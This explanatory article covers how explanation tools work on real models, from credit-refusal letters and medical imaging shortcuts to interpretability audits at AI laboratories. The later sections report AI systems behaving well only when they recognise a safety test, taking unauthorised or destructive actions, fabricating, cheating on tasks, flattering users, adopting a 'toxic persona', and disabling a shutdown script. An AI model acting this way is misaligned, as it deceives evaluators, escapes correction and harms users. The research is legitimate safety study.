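In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, stated that the duty applies however complex the lender's algorithm is. The Bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick a reason on the regulation's sample form unless it was the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents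 in May 2025 as it cut back on guidance generally, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on guidance because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

### One refusal under each rule

Consider the bank's model once more, and an applicant with a high income and no existing loan. She scores 0.50, just below the 0.55 she needs, and the bank turns her down. Her SHAP chart depends on which applicants the software compares her with:

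| Comparison group | Starting score | High income | No existing loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, no loan | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| All four kinds of applicant, equally common | 0.40 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Approved applicants only | 0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |

Each row adds up to 0.50 and is correct by SHAP's definition, but the first contains no reason for the refusal. An employee writing to the applicant from that chart could tell her only that her income was good.

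The second row does have a negative bar, but it looks too small to matter. Its value of −0.025 is half of the 0.05 by which she missed the cut-off, yet having a loan would have raised her score by 0.10 and got her approved. The third row shows the full effect because this model approves only high earners with loans. The last two rows resemble the comparisons in the American commentary, and both lead to the same reason. A chart that compares her with people who passed makes it easier to answer the legal question of why she failed.

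| Rule | What she should be able to learn | What the SHAP chart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the Austrian case | The bank used her income and her record of loans, and would have accepted her with an existing loan | The change that would have reversed the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | How the score entered the decision, and the main grounds for refusing her | What the bank did with the score, and whether anyone reviewed it |
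| US credit rules | Having no existing loan was the principal reason | A rule for deciding which bars count as reasons |

The wording of the letter needs as much care as the chart. The American sample form includes the phrase "limited credit experience", which would be wrong for an applicant who has used credit cards for ten years if the model looks only at loans. It could lead her to try to correct a credit record that has no errors. "You have no existing loan" is accurate but will seem absurd to her. The commentary still requires the letter to give the actual reason, even when its relevance is unclear.

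Real models have more columns, so a list of the top four reasons can go wrong in other ways. Suppose a bank records the same debt in three columns that each get −0.04, while a recent change of address gets −0.05. The change of address comes first on the list, although the debt lowered the score by 0.12 in total. The bank can prevent this by grouping related columns before it ranks them. Grouping may not remove the instability that Caraker and colleagues found between retrained models.

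A dashboard alone is unlikely to satisfy any of these rules, although it can supply much of the material. Someone at the bank has to choose the comparison group, combine the columns that describe the same fact, and put the result into a sentence.

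## Case reports of explanation tools applied to real models

Accurate reasons in a refusal letter may help the applicant, but they rarely change the model. In a few well-documented cases, mostly in medicine and AI laboratories, an explanation reached people who could act on it. Nobody planted a flaw in these cases, such as a hospital tag pasted onto the training images, so they are closer to ordinary use than the tests with planted flaws. They are also harder to judge, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

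### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another model, a list of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, the opposite of what any doctor would expect. Caruana and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

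The rule accurately described the records, so testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger of using it. Suppose 15% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but only 5% die because they receive intensive care, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records gives asthmatic patients a risk of 5%, and this prediction is accurate for held-out patients from the same hospitals. If a hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, its asthmatic patients lose the intensive care that kept their risk at 5%.

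The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. The networks were trained on the same records and presumably learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers worried more about similar patterns that nobody would notice.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive glassbox model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason. An expert can correct such a model by editing one term. Deleting the asthma column before training could be worse, since the model might learn the same pattern from wheezing.

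A doctor who already suspected that a model was mishandling asthma could have confirmed it in any of the models by changing only the asthma entry and running the model again. The readable models helped because they showed the pattern to people who had not thought to look for it. But doctors had to supply the explanation about intensive care, and a reader without medical training might have accepted the rule.

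### Shortcuts in X-rays and photographs of skin

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. The training images of infected patients often came from a different source than the other images, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes networks trained in the same way. They did almost perfectly on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals.

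That drop showed, without any explanation tool, that something was wrong. To find the cause, the researchers drew heat maps and trained networks to redraw positive X-rays as negative ones and vice versa. The results pointed to the edges of the image, the position of the patient's shoulders, and the letters that technicians add to mark left and right. When the researchers edited X-rays by hand, for example by swapping the letters between positive and negative images, the networks' outputs changed.

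The editing is the most convincing part, because heat maps can mark a printed tag that a network ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found. Having a good idea of what to look for also helped the researchers.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model at new hospitals can't replace this kind of investigation, because a shortcut may work there too. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises the bedside machine will look accurate at all of them but fail on patients who walk in with early symptoms.

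Some of the same researchers later examined classifiers that predict whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, in *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). They generated pairs of images of the same lesion, altered so that a classifier rated one as more likely to be melanoma, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment, as dermatologists do, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Unlike a heat map, this method shows which features affected a classifier's output as well as where they were in the image.

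Researchers can also check for shortcuts by training a model to predict something the images should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, and the networks did better than chance. They had presumably picked up differences between clinics and patient groups, which a network could also use to produce a believable diagnosis. The test takes little effort and can come before any heat maps, but it shows only that shortcuts are available, not which one a given medical model uses.

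### A perfect score on Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety tests

AI laboratories have a similar problem, because a language model can sometimes recognise a safety test. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against the intentions of a model's developers) on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay published that December by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and picked the most ethical action when it recognised one.

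Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety document, covers the effect on "honeypots" (situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving) and on longer simulated conversations.

Staff could have suspected the problem without looking inside the model, since models often write that they may be in a test. But the transcripts could not have shown what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. The steering experiment gave staff an estimate of this. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that steering worked better here than more complex techniques.

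The 8% still comes from an altered model. According to DeepMind's essay, the steering only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because subtracting a vector can have effects that its label doesn't predict, as Hewitt found. Subtracting this one may also have removed some ordinary caution.

### What Anthropic's 2026 system cards add

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels including "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Another summary, *Section 4a*, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model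 did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not consider the risk negligible.

Anthropic reported a similar finding in the card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June: the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and internal analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive".

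This adds to behavioural testing because a model that breaks a rule by mistake needs a different remedy from one that represents the rule and breaks it anyway. However, a learned feature labelled "security bypass" could be active whenever the model works on security, even when a user has authorised the work. To use such features as evidence that the model represented the rule it broke, researchers need to know how often the same features are active during permitted actions. If they are active in 90% of violations and 80% of permitted security work, they are poor evidence that the model represented the rule.

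By September, Anthropic had another model doing most of the reading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a Claude-based investigator with an NLA, the tool that turns activations into prose. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote or did. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

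In one group of cases, the model made something up, and the NLA's text described it as a fabrication. In another, the model took a consequential step the user had not requested, while its internal state represented the user as having approved it. Sometimes the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful when, according to the NLA's text, it had already decided. The NLA's text also described a long, simulated emotional-support conversation as a graded test, though neither the prompts nor the answers mentioned a grader.

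Any of these would have been hard to find from the transcripts alone. But ordinary monitoring had already flagged the transcripts that the investigation began with, so the NLA helped more to interpret incidents than to discover them. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version, and NLAs can invent details. The heavy use of Claude as a reviewer is another reason for care, since Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that the new model graded bad transcripts about 0.1 points out of ten more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

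Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, but it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the recent disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity tests, not to anything found with the NLA. Anthropic also concedes in the card that a sufficiently clever model could fool the assessment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

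### Recognising a test and acting on it

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a judge model to turn the investigator's readings into a score. The judge rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

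The complaint in the title seems right. The score measures how often recognising a test affected what the model did, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and the model recognises the test in 43% of them. If recognition always prevents misbehaviour, all the bad cases are in the other 57%, and the model misbehaves 3.5% of the time when it takes the situation for real. If the model misbehaves only when it thinks the consequences are fake, that rate is zero. The September investigation found some transcripts in which the model privately recognised a test and behaved well, and others in which it decided that the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action.

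Behavioural experiments can directly measure how a model acts when it is told it is being tested, without access to its internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

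OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if the purpose was wrong.

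An internal reading that shows only that the model thinks it is being tested may miss what matters most, which is what the model thinks the test is about. An NLA could in principle provide that, since it writes sentences. Hsu and Arnesen made a lot of progress by reading what the models wrote about the test's purpose and then changing the prompt.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues found through ordinary testing that a language model trained further on insecure code could start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. The behaviour was hard to explain because the new training data didn't mention those subjects.

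In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers investigated the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o further on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare its internal activity before and after. Several learned features had become more active. In ordinary text, the most influential one activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They propose that the bad advice strengthened a character the model had learned from its original training text, and that the model then answered other questions as that character too.

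The team tested the direction by steering models with it. Adding it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made a misaligned model behave better. This is good evidence that the direction can control the behaviour, although other directions also had some effect. The learned feature could also become more active when only a small part of the training data was bad, before the team's behavioural test detected a problem. This early warning is probably the most useful thing the SAE added.

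Much of the rest could have been done without the explanation tool. Some models' written reasoning referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona, so a person could have got the same idea by reading it. Training on a few hundred examples of good answers restored the model's behaviour, and anyone might have tried that without knowing about personas. OpenAI had also made the models misaligned on purpose, so this case was partly a laboratory test.

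### Why DeepMind's team changed its aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team gives up its earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team argues that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding, and that a nearly full account of a network still looks far out of reach. Models have also become capable enough for researchers to study safety problems in them directly, as in the Sonnet 4.5 case.

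The team's experience with SAEs was a major reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activity with few active features. This score improved, but the researchers could not say what a given improvement meant for understanding a model. They learned more by testing SAEs on specific tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers SAEs good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but it recommends building a dataset for the purpose when researchers know what they are looking for.

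It now judges a tool by a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger safety goal. A proxy task is suitable if success at it would change the researchers' minds about the larger goal. Examples include finding a hidden objective in a model, or making a risky prediction from an explanation and checking it. According to the essay, people can become too good at the proxy. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get full marks on a benchmark and miss real deception.

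The team also starts with the simplest methods, including ones that don't look inside the model. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two incompatible instructions and sometimes prioritized the mathematics. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

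Written reasoning can be unfaithful, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1, so the change of prompt is the more important evidence. The change doesn't prove that the model had no other motive, but it revealed an ordinary cause that the developers could fix and spared them an expensive study of the model's internals.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied with a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger lets a programmer see the program's state and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing inside a model this way would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example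 when a model behaves well and researchers want to know whether it is only pretending.

Gao also argues that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future models. The shutdown case depended on readable reasoning, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. The method that was sufficient for Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore soon be inadequate for newer models.

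Researchers have made some progress towards the ambitious goal of fully understanding models. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in small models trained from scratch to have few connections. Neurons picked at random from those models are also much less readable than those in the published circuits. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, and that full understanding may be impossible.

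One commenter on the essay doubts that the goal makes sense. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and the commenter argues that no one can keep track of that much detail. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the commenter sees little difference from DeepMind's approach. The objection succeeds if the goal is certainty, but engineers rely on debuggers without proving anything about the whole program.

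The two camps disagree less about what to do than the titles of their essays suggest. DeepMind's essay says some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, though its team is divided over how many. None of the medical or laboratory findings described here required a complete account of a model, which supports the pragmatic approach for problems people already suspect. Gao is mainly concerned with problems they don't suspect, for which published successes are a poor guide.

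### Investigations that nobody publishes

Suppose 200 teams apply a tool to faulty models and it finds the cause in 10 cases. All 10 successful teams publish, and so do 2 of the others. The success rate in the 12 published reports is 83%, even if every report is accurate, but the real rate is 5%. Teams that find nothing often don't publish because they usually can't tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find, and neither result makes a strong paper.

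Lists of successes don't correct for this. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the charge that the field has produced no major innovations by naming several improvements that came from interpretability research, including better image classifiers, and adds that the list could be very long. This is a fair reply to the claim that interpretability has never helped, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a tool is to help with the next model.

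DeepMind's standard may introduce a different bias. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers must always beat methods that don't look inside the model, only work that meets that requirement will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a real drawback, especially for young methods, but without the comparison it would be even harder to know which tools are worth paying for.

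Cases in which nobody used a tool are also hard to interpret. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", and argues that good internal tools might have traced this vague impression to a cause. That is possible, but Goodfire sells such tools, and the testers had already reported a problem without using one.

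Reports that include failures are the most informative. *AuditBench* counted every run, and DeepMind's team published its disappointing results with SAEs. System cards could include failures fairly easily too. For each investigation, a developer could state beforehand what it suspected, then report how many transcripts the investigator read, how many of those turned up nothing, and how often the investigator flagged ordinary, harmless transcripts.
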